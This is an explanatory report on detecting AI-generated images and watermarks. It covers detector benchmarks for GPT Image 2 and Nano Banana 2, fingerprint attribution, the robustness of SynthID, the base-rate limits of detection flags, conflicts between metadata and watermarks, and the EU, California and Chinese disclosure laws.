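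The benchmark has 726 real and 726 generated pictures for each of the two models. Each set of 726 contains 216 pictures of natural scenes, faces and animals; 313 structured pictures such as receipts, tables and web pages; and 197 that mix the two. The table shows the accuracy of four recent detectors on the new pictures and on two older benchmarks, GenImage and UFD.

| Detector | GenImage | UFD | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana 2 |
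|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 91.6% | 96.9% | 82.5% | 80.7% |
| PGC | 98.3% | 90.6% | 57.2% | 72.8% |
| GAPL | 96.7% | 97.2% | 75.1% | 81.1% |
| IAPL | 96.7% | 95.6% | 70.4% | 72.3% |

The 57.2% for PGC is probably a mistake. Every other figure in the last two columns is the average of the detector's results on the three types of content, but PGC's three results for GPT Image 2 average 68.7%. Even with that correction, all four detectors did worse on the new pictures.

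Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker artifacts in the new models' pictures, but how they prepared the pictures may also have contributed. They shrank every picture to 320 by 320 pixels and used JPEG compression and mild blur to imitate what happens to pictures online. Shrinking alone, from an original width of 1,024 pixels, removes or distorts any pattern that repeats more often than every 6.4 pixels. Of the peaks that an 8-pixel grid can produce along a row, only the one at 1/8 cycles per pixel would survive intact. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable test for pictures that have circulated online, but it may underestimate how well detectors work on original files.

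The detectors GAPL and IAPL had especially low detection rates on structured pictures from GPT Image 2, catching 42% and 44% of them, while LTD caught 86%. In one of the paper's analyses, PGC wrongly flagged 80.6% of the real natural pictures as generated.

Accuracy on local edits is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues report results by type of content but not by how they made the pictures. In one edited picture they show, their own detector, SAP-DSP, responded most strongly near the changed object, while the other detectors' responses were scattered.

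SAP-DSP examines texture separately from structure, such as the edges of letters and the lines of tables, and then weights the two according to the picture. Its average accuracy was about 92% for both generators. But the researchers trained it on about half of the benchmark, and it is unclear whether they retrained the other four detectors in the same way. If they did not, some of SAP-DSP's lead comes from its training on pictures from the same two generators.

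### A second test of GPT Image 2

Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested four detectors on 2,000 pictures that people had posted on X as the work of GPT Image 2 in the week after its launch, and on 2,000 real photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and early 2014. Three of the detectors were free programs trained before GPT Image 2 existed. The fourth, from the company Hive, limited the number of checks, so Ali tested it on 400 of the pictures, half of them real.

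| Detector | Pictures tested | Generated pictures caught | Real pictures flagged by mistake | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-A | 4,000 | 85.0% | 16.8% | 84.1% |
| M-B | 4,000 | 79.1% | 5.5% | 86.8% |
| M-C (Community Forensics) | 4,000 | 7.5% | 0.05% | 53.7% |
| Hive | 400 | 84.0% | 0% | 92.0% |

Community Forensics did badly even though its developers trained it on 2.7 million images, including pictures from 4,803 generators. It usually gave generated pictures higher scores than real ones, but most generated pictures still scored below its threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many more, but someone checking a single picture from an unfamiliar generator can't know where to set it.

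Hive made no mistakes on the 200 real photographs, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.8%. The photographs were also at least 12 years old, and modern phones process pictures much more heavily, so the result may not hold for newer photographs. The only evidence that GPT Image 2 made the generated pictures is that users said so.

Requiring at least two of the four detectors to flag a picture caught 89% of the generated pictures in the smaller set and wrongly flagged 2% of the real ones. This was more accurate than Hive alone, but only by six pictures out of 400. Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes, and no two detectors in this test caught very similar sets of generated pictures. Tan and colleagues asked four general-purpose AI models from different developers to judge pictures, but combining their answers helped very little because the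 models tended to be wrong about the same pictures.

### Naming the model from its fingerprint

Fingerprint attribution began with cameras. As *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* explains, small manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor leave the same faint pattern in every photograph it takes. Researchers applied the idea to generators. To estimate a model's fingerprint, they average the *residuals* of many of its pictures, meaning what is left after denoising. To find the source of a new picture, the software compares its residual $r$ with the fingerprint $f_y$ of each candidate model $y$:

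$$\rho_y=\frac{\sum_i r_i f_{y,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i f_{y,i}^2}}.$$

It then chooses the model with the highest correlation.

The method works best if the model adds the same pattern to every picture. But Klier and Baier (2026) found that the noise in generated pictures is not mainly additive, contrary to earlier assumptions. If a pattern changes with the content, some of it cancels out in the average. Many newer systems instead use a network trained to recognise each model's pictures.

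Software can sometimes identify which commercial generator made an image. In Ali's test, Hive also predicted which model had made each picture. Of the 168 pictures it recognised as generated, it attributed 117 (70%) to GPT Image 2, 12 to the older gpt-image-1.5, and the rest to other models, including Reve and Gemini 3. Some attributions that look wrong may be correct, since the users' labels are unverified.

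### What compression and resizing do to fingerprints

In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) of the University of Edinburgh tested how well fingerprints survive small changes to a picture. They applied 14 attribution methods to 256-by-256-pixel pictures of faces from 12 research generators. They then altered pictures that each method had attributed correctly and counted how many it now got wrong. One change was JPEG compression at quality 95, which is milder than many websites apply. Another was shrinking a picture to 90% of its size and enlarging it again. The table shows six of the methods.

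| What the method uses | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct results lost after JPEG | Correct results lost after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features from a trained network | 98% | 34% | 49% |
| Frequency statistics of small blocks | 95% | 45% | 81% |
| How often pixel values occur together | 91% | 46% | 51% |
| How fast strength falls with frequency | 79% | 48% | 99% |
| Residual left by denoising | 67% | 4% | 5% |
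| Deviation of pixel values from those of real pictures | 64% | 0.2% | 0% |

Across all 14 methods, losses ranged from 0.2% to 48% after compression and from 0% to 99% after resizing. The robust methods were less accurate before the pictures were altered. The best method on unaltered pictures had losses that varied enormously between the researchers' five training runs. Deliberate attempts to remove fingerprints often caused even larger losses. Making a picture look like the work of a chosen model was harder than removing its fingerprint.

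Yao suggests in the University of Edinburgh's March 2026 announcement, *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack study finds*, that many fingerprint-based detectors might fail as soon as someone shares or edits a picture. The experiments support this for identifying which generator made an image, but they did not test the easier task of telling real images from fake ones. An edit could hide which of 12 generators made a face without making it look like a photograph. In earlier work that Yao and Juarez review, compression lowered the accuracy of one spectral real-or-fake detector by 10 to 20%, while a neural network's accuracy stayed at around 90%.

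Newer attribution methods may be sturdier. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) reports strong robustness to blur and to JPEG compression down to quality 85. Its system compares a picture with a database that can contain as few as one example from each generator, but with so few examples it scored only 53.3% on a measure of how high the correct matches ranked.

### Checking that a provider served the promised model

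A customer who pays for pictures from a particular model usually cannot see which model is running. The provider could pass an audit with a good model and later switch to a cheaper one. FARE, a system that Yao and Juarez published in September 2026, checks for such a switch using only the pictures.

An auditor first collects pictures from the approved generator, with the provider's cooperation. The researchers used 100,000 pictures for training and another 10,000 to set the threshold. FARE divides each picture into patches, filters out most of the visible content and scores how unusual the remaining fine detail is. It then averages the scores of only the most unusual patches, because averaging the whole picture could hide a few unusual areas.

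FARE's training includes no pictures from other generators. Instead, it slightly alters approved pictures and learns to reject the altered versions. Without these examples, it recognised hardly any substitutions.

With the threshold set to reject 1% of genuine pictures, FARE caught more than 99% of pictures from different families of generator. When one version of Stable Diffusion replaced another, it caught 93% on average and 86% in the hardest case, the switch from version 1.4 to 1.5. The best older method averaged only 18% on these switches.

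For the same Stable Diffusion switches, FARE caught only 62% of substituted pictures at a 0.1% false alarm rate. Averaging the scores of five pictures raised this to 98%. Subtle cost-cutting was also harder to detect. When a provider cut the generation steps in Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 20 to 10, FARE caught 81% of single pictures at a 1% false alarm rate.

A watermark can't replace this kind of audit, because the provider could add the approved model's watermark to another model's pictures. But FARE is of little use for tracing a picture found online, since it flags a compressed or resized image as a breach unless the auditor included those changes at the start. Yao and Juarez did not test it on any commercial service.

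### Detecting a watermark without knowing the scheme

Ao and colleagues tried to detect whether a picture contains any invisible watermark, even one from an unfamiliar system. They call this task agnostic watermark presence detection (AWPD) and suggest that platforms could use it to screen pictures for copyright marks. Their program, FSNet, is trained to suppress coarse content and amplify fine detail. FSNet does not read the message in a watermark or identify the watermark's owner.

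Their collection covers nine schemes, with 94,000 watermarked and 96,000 supposedly unmarked pictures. In each round, they trained FSNet on eight schemes and tested it on the ninth, with equal numbers of marked and unmarked pictures.

| Scheme left out of training | Where the mark is | FSNet's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | Changes by a trained network | 98.5% |
| DWT | Chosen frequency bands | 94.5% |
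| DCT | Chosen frequencies | 93.1% |
| StegaStamp | Changes by a trained network | 91.5% |
| Stable Signature | Adjusted image decoder | 90.1% |
| SynthID | Changes by a trained network | 89.4% |
| Tree-Ring | Starting noise | 85.9% |
| LSB | Last binary digit of pixels | 59.4% |
| Patchwork | Brightness of chosen pixels | 58.7% |

FSNet did little better than guessing on LSB and Patchwork. Ao and colleagues explain that LSB's changes are too weak and Patchwork's too scattered for the network to detect. FSNet also did worse when the researchers removed similar schemes from its training data, so a new kind of watermark could be harder to detect than the table suggests.

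The decimals in the accuracy figures are unreliable, because for HiDDeN, DWT and Stable Signature the paper reports F1 scores (which combine missed marks and false alarms) that are too high for the stated accuracy on a balanced test. The SynthID result has a more serious problem, which is that all the marked pictures came from a single generator.

### Has the program learned the generator or its watermark?

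A detector trained to tell photographs from Gemini images, which all contain a SynthID watermark, can use any difference that separates the two groups. If the watermark is easier to detect than the generator's own traces, the detector may learn the watermark instead. It would still do well in an ordinary test, because the Gemini images in the test would also be watermarked.

Testing all four combinations of picture and watermark would reveal which of the two it had learned:

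| Test picture | If it learned the generator's traces | If it learned the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, marked | Flags it | Flags it |
| Generated, unmarked | Flags it | Misses it |
| Photograph, marked | Passes it | Flags it |
| Photograph, unmarked | Passes it | Passes it |

Zhang and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their generated pictures probably contained SynthID, which Google designed to survive moderate compression and resizing. SAP-DSP trained on these pictures, so it is the detector most likely to have learned to recognise SynthID. The other four are less likely to have done so if they trained only on the older benchmarks.

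Conversely, a program meant to detect watermarks can learn to recognise generators. Ao and colleagues took all 2,000 of their SynthID pictures from Google's Imagen 4 Fast and had no unmarked copies of them, so FSNet may have responded partly to traces of Imagen. Their "unmarked" pictures may also include some from Gemini 3, which would probably have contained SynthID. The 89.4% result is therefore weak evidence that FSNet can detect SynthID itself.

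Yao and Juarez largely avoid the problem in *Smudged Fingerprints* by using research generators that anyone can run, so no company service adds a watermark to the pictures. Their results show that generators can leave recognisable traces of their own. OpenAI documents no invisible watermark for DALL·E 3, so the grid in that model's pictures suggests that commercial generators can leave such traces too.

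Ali's test provides a partial control for GPT Image 2, because it happened to span OpenAI's introduction of SynthID. OpenAI's checker found the watermark in only 36 of the 200 generated pictures. M-A flagged 169 of the 200 and missed 31, so it must have flagged at least 133 of the 164 in which the checker found no watermark. The checker may have missed some marks, but it found none in the 145 pictures posted before 25 April, and M-A must have flagged at least 114 of those. M-A therefore did not need SynthID to recognise most of these earlier pictures, though they may have contained another watermark that OpenAI has not identified.

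SynthID probably did not cause the first complaints about grain in GPT Image 2 pictures, because it first appeared in Ali's sample on 25 April, three days after the forum thread about noise began. A change of watermark could have contributed to the improvement that users reported by 27 April, but so could an unrelated fix. Any before-and-after comparison of the grain should therefore use 25 April as the dividing date, not 19 May, when OpenAI announced SynthID.

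One way to keep a company's watermark from influencing a test is to compare pictures from the same service. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) does this to test a watermark that works by choosing among several pictures with a secret key, without changing any pixels. For each of 300 prompts, the researchers requested eight candidates and one control picture from a GPT Image 2.5 model. Any watermark OpenAI added should be in both the candidates and the controls, so it could not explain a difference between them.

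To test passive detectors, researchers could use Meta's free Pixel Seal software to watermark half of a set of photographs and half of a set of pictures from a downloadable generator. They could then train a detector on marked generated pictures and unmarked photographs, and test it on all four kinds of image. Doing the same with SynthID would require help from Google or a partner.

Without such a control, high accuracy shows that software can recognise a company's pictures as delivered, but not that it would recognise them without the watermark. A detector that had learned SynthID could fail if Google changed the watermark, and could flag a real photograph that someone had edited slightly with a Google tool. It would also add little evidence to a positive result from Google's own SynthID detector, because both might be responding to the same watermark.

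## What does a found or missing watermark prove?

A detected watermark is good evidence that a participating company's AI tool made or edited at least part of the picture. It doesn't show how much of the picture is generated, whether the picture is misleading or who made it. A negative result proves much less, because many generated pictures contain no mark that the detector can find. Determined attackers can also weaken or forge watermarks, so neither result is conclusive when someone has a strong motive to deceive.

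### Google's test of SynthID-O

The most detailed accuracy figures for SynthID come from Google's own test of SynthID-O, the version for outside partners. Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied 30 everyday edits, such as rotation, compression, photo filters and overlaid text. They tried each edit at a random strength and at its most severe setting. They set each watermarking method's detection threshold to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The table shows the share of marked pictures detected by SynthID-O and by WAM, the method with the next best average.

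| Edits | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, strongest | WAM, random strength | WAM, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edits, on average | 99.98% | 99.72% | 90.62% | 83.37% |
| Several edits combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 96.08% | 55.96% |
| Spatial changes, such as rotation | 99.98% | 99.97% | 84.34% | 76.04% |
| Changes in quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.38% |

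Google set the false positive rate at 0.1% to compare the methods fairly. That rate is an average across the strongest edits, so some edits may cause more false alarms than others. Google also chose which edits to test. It trained SynthID to withstand a wide range of edits, while other developers had prepared their methods for different and often shorter lists. Some of SynthID-O's lead may come from a closer match between its training and the test. The versions that mark pictures from Gemini and ChatGPT may do better or worse.

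### What outsiders have found

Independent tests since then have been too small to confirm Google's figures. Indicator gave Gemini 10 slightly edited screenshots of pictures that Gemini had generated, and it recognised all of them. It failed on another picture that a student had heavily cropped and distorted. The EBU's reviewers found that photographing a screen can also defeat the detector.

Ali tested OpenAI's checker on 200 real photographs, and it found no watermarks. The false positive rate could still be as high as 1.8%. The checker found a watermark in 36 (65%) of the 55 GPT Image 2 pictures posted on or after 25 April 2026, the date the watermark first appeared in the sample. The 65% is not a detection rate, because some of the other 19 pictures may never have had a watermark. Users may have made them before OpenAI started adding it, and OpenAI may have introduced it gradually.

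There is also evidence of false alarms. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector, which suggests at least some of the results were wrong or misleading. But someone may have used an AI tool on a picture before the politician received it. We can't calculate a false positive rate from these five cases without knowing how many real images were checked.

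Some errors come from the software around the detector. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, tested Gemini by uploading a real photograph and a generated picture in the same chat. Whichever he uploaded first, Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file, so a generated picture could make a real one appear to have a watermark. Google told him on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault. The standalone portal that Google has since opened to the public doesn't deliver its results through a chatbot conversation.

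### How many flags are right?

Even a very accurate detector can produce many false alarms if few of the pictures it checks have a watermark. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the standard formula for the share of flags that are correct:

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of pictures that are marked, $T$ is the true positive rate and $F$ is the false positive rate. The paper applies the formula to software that looks for generated pictures without a watermark, but it works for any detector.

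Suppose a platform checks a million pictures, of which 1%, or 10,000, have a watermark. At SynthID-O's average rate of 99.98%, the detector finds about 9,998 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 990,000 unmarked pictures, which is 990 false alarms. About 91% of the flags are right, and roughly one in eleven is wrong. The result depends heavily on how common marked pictures are:

| Share of pictures that are marked | Correct flags per million pictures | False alarms per million pictures | Share of flags that are right |
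|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 499,900 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9,998 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |

A flag is therefore more convincing if there was already reason to suspect the picture. If a journalist checks only suspicious pictures and half of them are marked, almost every flag is right. A flag is less convincing when a platform scans everything its users upload, and Gowal and colleagues expect companies to run detectors on most of the content that people share online.

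A stricter threshold would make flags more reliable. For 99.9% of flags to be right when 1% of pictures are marked, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000, or about 10 false alarms per million pictures. With the calibration method that Gowal and colleagues describe, setting a threshold that strict takes at least 99,999 pictures known to be unmarked. A stricter threshold would also make the detector miss more marks that editing had weakened.

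Google has not published the threshold its public detector uses. According to Rijo, the portal's guidance mentions false alarms "in very rare cases" but gives no rate. Rijo also reports that Google says it receives 1 million verification requests a day across images, video and audio. If half of those were for unmarked files and 0.1% of the unmarked files were wrongly flagged, there would be 500 false alarms a day. The guidance suggests the real number is lower, but outsiders can't calculate it.

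### What a positive result leaves open

A correct positive result can mean that only part of a picture is generated. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the result applies to "all or part" of an image. For a video, the portal shows which segments are marked, but for an image it reports only whether there is a mark.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street and uses the generative editor in Google Photos to replace a distracting sign. The photograph may now contain SynthID, although the flood is real. A Gemini picture of an invented flood would also contain it. Someone who wanted to deny the real flood could truthfully cite the detector as evidence that AI had altered the photograph. An investigator would need the original file, a record of the edits or other pictures of the street to tell the two cases apart.

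A watermark is not evidence of deception either. Advertisers, teachers and hobbyists publish generated pictures without pretending they are photographs, and an unmarked real photograph can mislead people if its caption is false. OpenAI warns that its checker does not show whether content is accurate or presented in the right context, or who created it or why.

A positive result may not identify the model. OpenAI's developer guide to its checker, *Content provenance*, shows an example of a positive SynthID result with the model and date left blank. The watermark's payload could hold more information, but it is more fragile than the mark itself. After the strongest combined edits in Google's test, SynthID-O still detected 98% of marked pictures but read only 89% of the payload bits correctly, or about 14 errors in 136 bits. Error correction, which the test did not use, might repair some of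 the damage.

A company could reduce false accusations by storing a short code computed from every picture it generates, and confirming a detected watermark only if the picture also matches a stored code. Gowal and colleagues explored this as a defence against forged marks. But the codes take up storage, and chance matches become more common as the collection grows. It is unknown whether Google's public detector uses this check.

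### Why a negative result proves little

A negative result has many possible explanations besides a real photograph:

- The generator may not add a watermark, or may add one that the detector doesn't cover.
- The picture may be older than the watermark, or come from an older model that doesn't add it.
- Compression, cropping or other edits may have damaged the mark.
- The picture may be too simple to mark, or the AI edit too small.

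Google's own advice is inconsistent. Its help page says that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, the image "wasn’t created or edited by Google AI", but also says that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. The portal's guidance, as Rijo reports it, is more accurate because it says that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI.

How much a negative result proves depends on the question. Suppose a picture is equally likely to be an ordinary photograph or an image from a Google model that always adds a watermark, and the detector finds 98% of those watermarks. If it finds none in the picture, the chance that the picture came from the Google model falls from 50% to about 2%.

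Now suppose the question is whether any AI system made the picture. The chance that one did is again 50%, but only 40% of generated pictures come from companies whose marks the detector can read. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that the picture is generated only to about 38%. A better detector would hardly change this, because most of the missed pictures have no mark for it to find.

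Treating a negative result as proof of authenticity could therefore do harm. Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that these tools may create false confidence in content marked as genuine. The risk is greatest when a tool's answer goes beyond what it has measured. In January 2026, reporters asked Gemini to look for SynthID in a picture posted by the White House, which had been altered to show an activist crying during her arrest. According to The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026), one of Gemini's replies did not mention SynthID and called the picture "an authentic photograph", a mistake that a detector reporting only "no watermark found" would not have made.

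### When metadata and watermark disagree

Metadata and watermarks fail in different ways, so checking both tells you more than checking either alone. OpenAI's checker looks for the two signals separately and gives no overall verdict. Its developer guide includes an illustrative response, not a measured case, in which the checker finds trusted C2PA metadata from OpenAI but no SynthID watermark.

C2PA metadata normally includes a code calculated from the file's contents, and saving the picture in another format or compressing it again makes the code invalid. If the metadata is still valid and OpenAI signed it, later compression probably didn't remove the watermark. More likely, OpenAI never added one, perhaps because the picture came from an older model, or the detector missed a watermark in an unaltered file. The metadata is still good evidence that OpenAI's tools generated the picture.

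Images on social media often have a watermark but no metadata. X removes metadata from uploaded pictures, so the watermark was the only signal OpenAI's checker could find in Ali's test.

Sometimes the watermark and the metadata conflict. If someone edits a generated picture, the editing program may attach a valid metadata record that lists the edit but does not mention AI, while the watermark is still in the pixels. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, showed that this can happen without anyone breaking the metadata's cryptography. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is complete or true.

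The researchers generated 500 pictures, watermarked them with Meta's Pixel Seal, and attached metadata that either disclosed the use of AI or described only a human edit. When they uploaded one picture to a public website that reads Content Credentials, the site presented it as AI-generated or human-edited according to the metadata, without checking for a watermark.

They then combined the two checks, flagging any picture that had both an AI watermark and valid metadata that didn't mention AI. This rule classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including copies they had compressed, cropped or processed to resemble a screenshot.

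The perfect score mainly shows that Pixel Seal survived those changes, because comparing the two signals is simple once the software reads both correctly. The test did not cover SynthID, real photographs, or pictures with valid metadata and no watermark. The website also displayed a warning that it did not recognise the researchers' certificate, which they had issued themselves. Still, the experiment is a good reason to check both signals, since checking only one would have missed the conflict.

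OpenAI's checker and Gemini can now read both watermarks and C2PA metadata, but users may still have to notice a conflict themselves. If a picture has a SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata from an editing program, OpenAI's checker will report the watermark as detected and the C2PA signal as "not detected", because OpenAI did not sign the metadata. Users have to look at the details to see the valid record from someone else.

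| Metadata | Watermark | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | AI made or edited the picture |
| Valid, discloses AI | Not found | AI made or edited the picture, but it may never have had a watermark |
| Missing | Found | AI made or edited at least part of the picture, and the metadata may have been lost |
| Valid, no mention of AI | Found | The signals conflict, so look for an earlier version |
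| Valid, no mention of AI | Not found | Consistent with a real photograph, but not proof |
| Missing | Not found | Very little |

A watermark can conflict with an image's recorded history without anyone having lied. A camera may have signed a real photograph that someone later edited with a Google tool, or an artist may have retouched a generated picture and recorded only the retouching.

### Should detectors be secret or public?

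A company can keep its detector private, let others submit images to it, or publish the software. The main argument for secrecy is that attackers can learn more from a detector they can use freely or inspect. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make large-scale attacks too expensive. Google and OpenAI both limit how many checks a user can run.

But outsiders can't properly challenge a result from a secret detector. In the White House case, Gemini's first answer to The Intercept was that SynthID had found Google's mark, and the publication reported this. Gemini's second answer was that the picture was authentic, and its third was that SynthID had found no Google mark. Google could not reproduce the first result and did not explain the difference. The reporters had no other public way to check for SynthID at the time, so they could not establish whether the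 first answer was a false alarm or the later ones had missed a real mark.

Limits on the number of checks also make error rates hard to measure. By the method Ali used, a tester would need to check about 3,700 unmarked pictures and get no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. At Ali's pace of about 100 checks a day, this would take 37 days. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 10 years. Organisations that obtain higher limits may now be able to run a large test of OpenAI's detector.

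Publishing the detector would let anyone measure its errors, but Gowal and colleagues warn that marks are particularly easy to remove when attackers have it. They suggest future work on watermarks with cryptographic signatures, which could let anyone check a mark while only the company could create a valid one.

For now, a public detection service with limits on use is probably the best compromise, because it lets people check a disputed picture without giving attackers the software. Companies should also let independent laboratories run several hundred thousand unmarked pictures through their detectors and publish the number of false alarms. Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have published such an audit, so courts and newsrooms have no measured error rate for the detectors they use.

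## What do laws require, and do the marks reach viewers as labels?

The EU, California, China and India now require companies to put machine-readable marks in generated pictures, though California's rule covers only large services. The rules on telling viewers that a picture is generated are less consistent. Platforms often lose or ignore the marks, and in a 2025 audit they labelled only about 30% of generated posts.

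### A mark for software and a label for people

The laws create two separate duties. One is to include a machine-readable mark so that software can identify a picture as generated. The other is to disclose this visibly so that viewers know it too.

An invisible watermark can meet only the first duty, because it is designed to go unnoticed. A visible artifact meets neither. Grain in a picture of foliage, for example, doesn't show an ordinary viewer that a generator made the picture. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the EU's guide to complying with its rules, concluded that software for recognising unmarked pictures was not yet mature enough to meet the legal standard.

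Even if the grain in GPT Image 2 pictures had been a watermark, it would not have counted as a visible disclosure. It would also have been a poor machine-readable mark under the code, which defines a watermark as imperceptible.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act assigns the two duties to different parties. Paragraph 2 requires *providers*, the companies that put generators on the market, to mark generated or manipulated pictures in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as such. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

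Paragraph 4 requires *deployers*, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, to disclose deepfakes. The Act defines these as generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The disclosure must be clear and reach viewers no later than when they first see the picture. A less intrusive disclosure is enough for obviously artistic or satirical works.

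A cartoon dragon from Gemini therefore needs a mark but no label. A realistic picture of a real minister taking a bribe needs a mark, and it also needs a label if a company or a campaign publishes it. Article 50 doesn't require a private person who posts the same picture for fun to label it, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. In the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, the European Union gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems on the market before August. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April, so it could use the extra time for that product. Images 2.5 came out in September and may have had to comply at once, depending on whether a new version counts as a new system. The extension did not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes. Jarovsky (2026), in *New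 AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reported that the grace period ended on 2 December, so both duties are now fully in force.

Breaking either rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The omnibus also gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, probably including ChatGPT and Gemini. National authorities supervise most other companies. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says their main reference will be the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

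### What the EU's code adds

The Act doesn't name a technology, so a code of practice sets out measures for complying with it. Six independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance. Other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate, and the Commission says that authorities will assess these case by case. Signing does not prove compliance, and the omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

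By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section on marking, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, according to the European Commission (2026). Adobe, Apple, ByteDance, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list, but this doesn't show that they are breaking the law.

For pictures, the code requires at least two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. A company may use a single technique instead of both layers if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as the two together. Midjourney's ID tag would not be enough for a signatory without that proof.

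The code also explains the Act's four tests, and applies them to a company's marks and detectors as a whole:

| Test | What the code asks for |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | People can get a detection result and understand it |
| Reliability | Low error rates on varied content, including content that the company's system did not make |
| Robustness | Marks survive common changes, such as compression, screenshots and cropping, and resist removal and forgery |
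| Interoperability | People can check for different companies' marks without trying every detector, with a first solution by 2 February 2027 |

The list of common changes includes photographing a screen and cropping. Google's detector failed when the EBU's reviewers photographed a screen, and Meta's often failed on cropped images in the Reuters test. Both companies have signed the code, but the duty applies only as far as is technically feasible. One failure on a photographed screen, or failures on a set of heavily cropped pictures, would not establish a breach.

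The code sets no maximum error rate, and until there are recognised benchmarks, companies report results from their own tests. Detectors that perform very differently can therefore all count as having "low" error rates. The false positive rate in Google's own test was 0.1%. If the rate were 1% instead, and 1% of a platform's pictures were marked, about half of the pictures it flagged would be unmarked.

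Signatories must provide a free detector and state whether a result comes from metadata or a watermark. They must also let independent researchers, news media and fact-checkers run unlimited checks for free. Google would therefore have to exempt these groups from its portal's limits or offer them another route. Either change would also allow a large independent test of false alarms. It is unknown whether Google has made either one.

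The code makes visible labels optional for providers but encourages them to give users a button for adding one. Deployers who sign the code must label their deepfakes with an icon whose main element is the letters "AI". People must be able to notice the icon without clicking, and the code suggests placing it in the top right corner of a picture. Gemini's sparkle has no letters, so a deployer could not rely on it as the label.

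The EU provides free icons for "generated" and "modified" content. In tests in several member states, users noticed and understood the icons better when the icons included a word like these.

### California's latent and manifest disclosures

The California AI Transparency Act makes the same distinction, calling a machine-readable mark a *latent disclosure* and a mark that people can see a *manifest disclosure*. Since 2 August 2026, the act has applied to publicly accessible generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis.

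The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires companies that run large image generators to put a latent (hidden) disclosure in every picture, but only to offer users a manifest (visible) one. The manifest disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and understandable to a reasonable person, but users don't have to include it. A company can therefore comply even if nearly all its pictures circulate without a visible label.

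The latent disclosure has to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, as far as this is technically feasible and reasonable. It can do so directly or through a link to a permanent website. A 136-bit watermark like SynthID-O's could hold only 17 ordinary text characters, too few for all this information, but it could carry an identifier that a detector looks up in the company's records. C2PA metadata has room for the full details.

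Companies must also provide a free public detection tool. The act limits what they can store from the pictures people submit to it, including any personal information in the provenance data. Violations carry a civil penalty of $5,000, and each day counts separately. If a court counted one violation a day, a year-long failure would cost about $1.8 million, which is small for a company the size of Google.

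From 1 January 2027, *California Assembly Bill 853* will require large platforms to check whether content contains provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. Platforms must tell users when such data is available and may not knowingly remove it. The rule covers social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users.

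C2PA metadata clearly falls within this rule. SynthID probably doesn't, because it is one company's system and not a published standard. If a screenshot has lost its metadata but still contains SynthID, a platform may have no duty to look for the watermark. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones will also have to let users add a latent disclosure to real photographs, which could help people establish that a picture is genuine.

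In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal California's act, whose first duties took effect in August 2026, but a court or Congress could still block or override those duties.

### China and India

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go further than the EU's or California's in requiring visible labels. Services that generate realistic images must normally add a visible label and put a machine-readable one in the file's metadata. The measures encourage invisible watermarks but do not require them. Users can request an image without the visible label if they first accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

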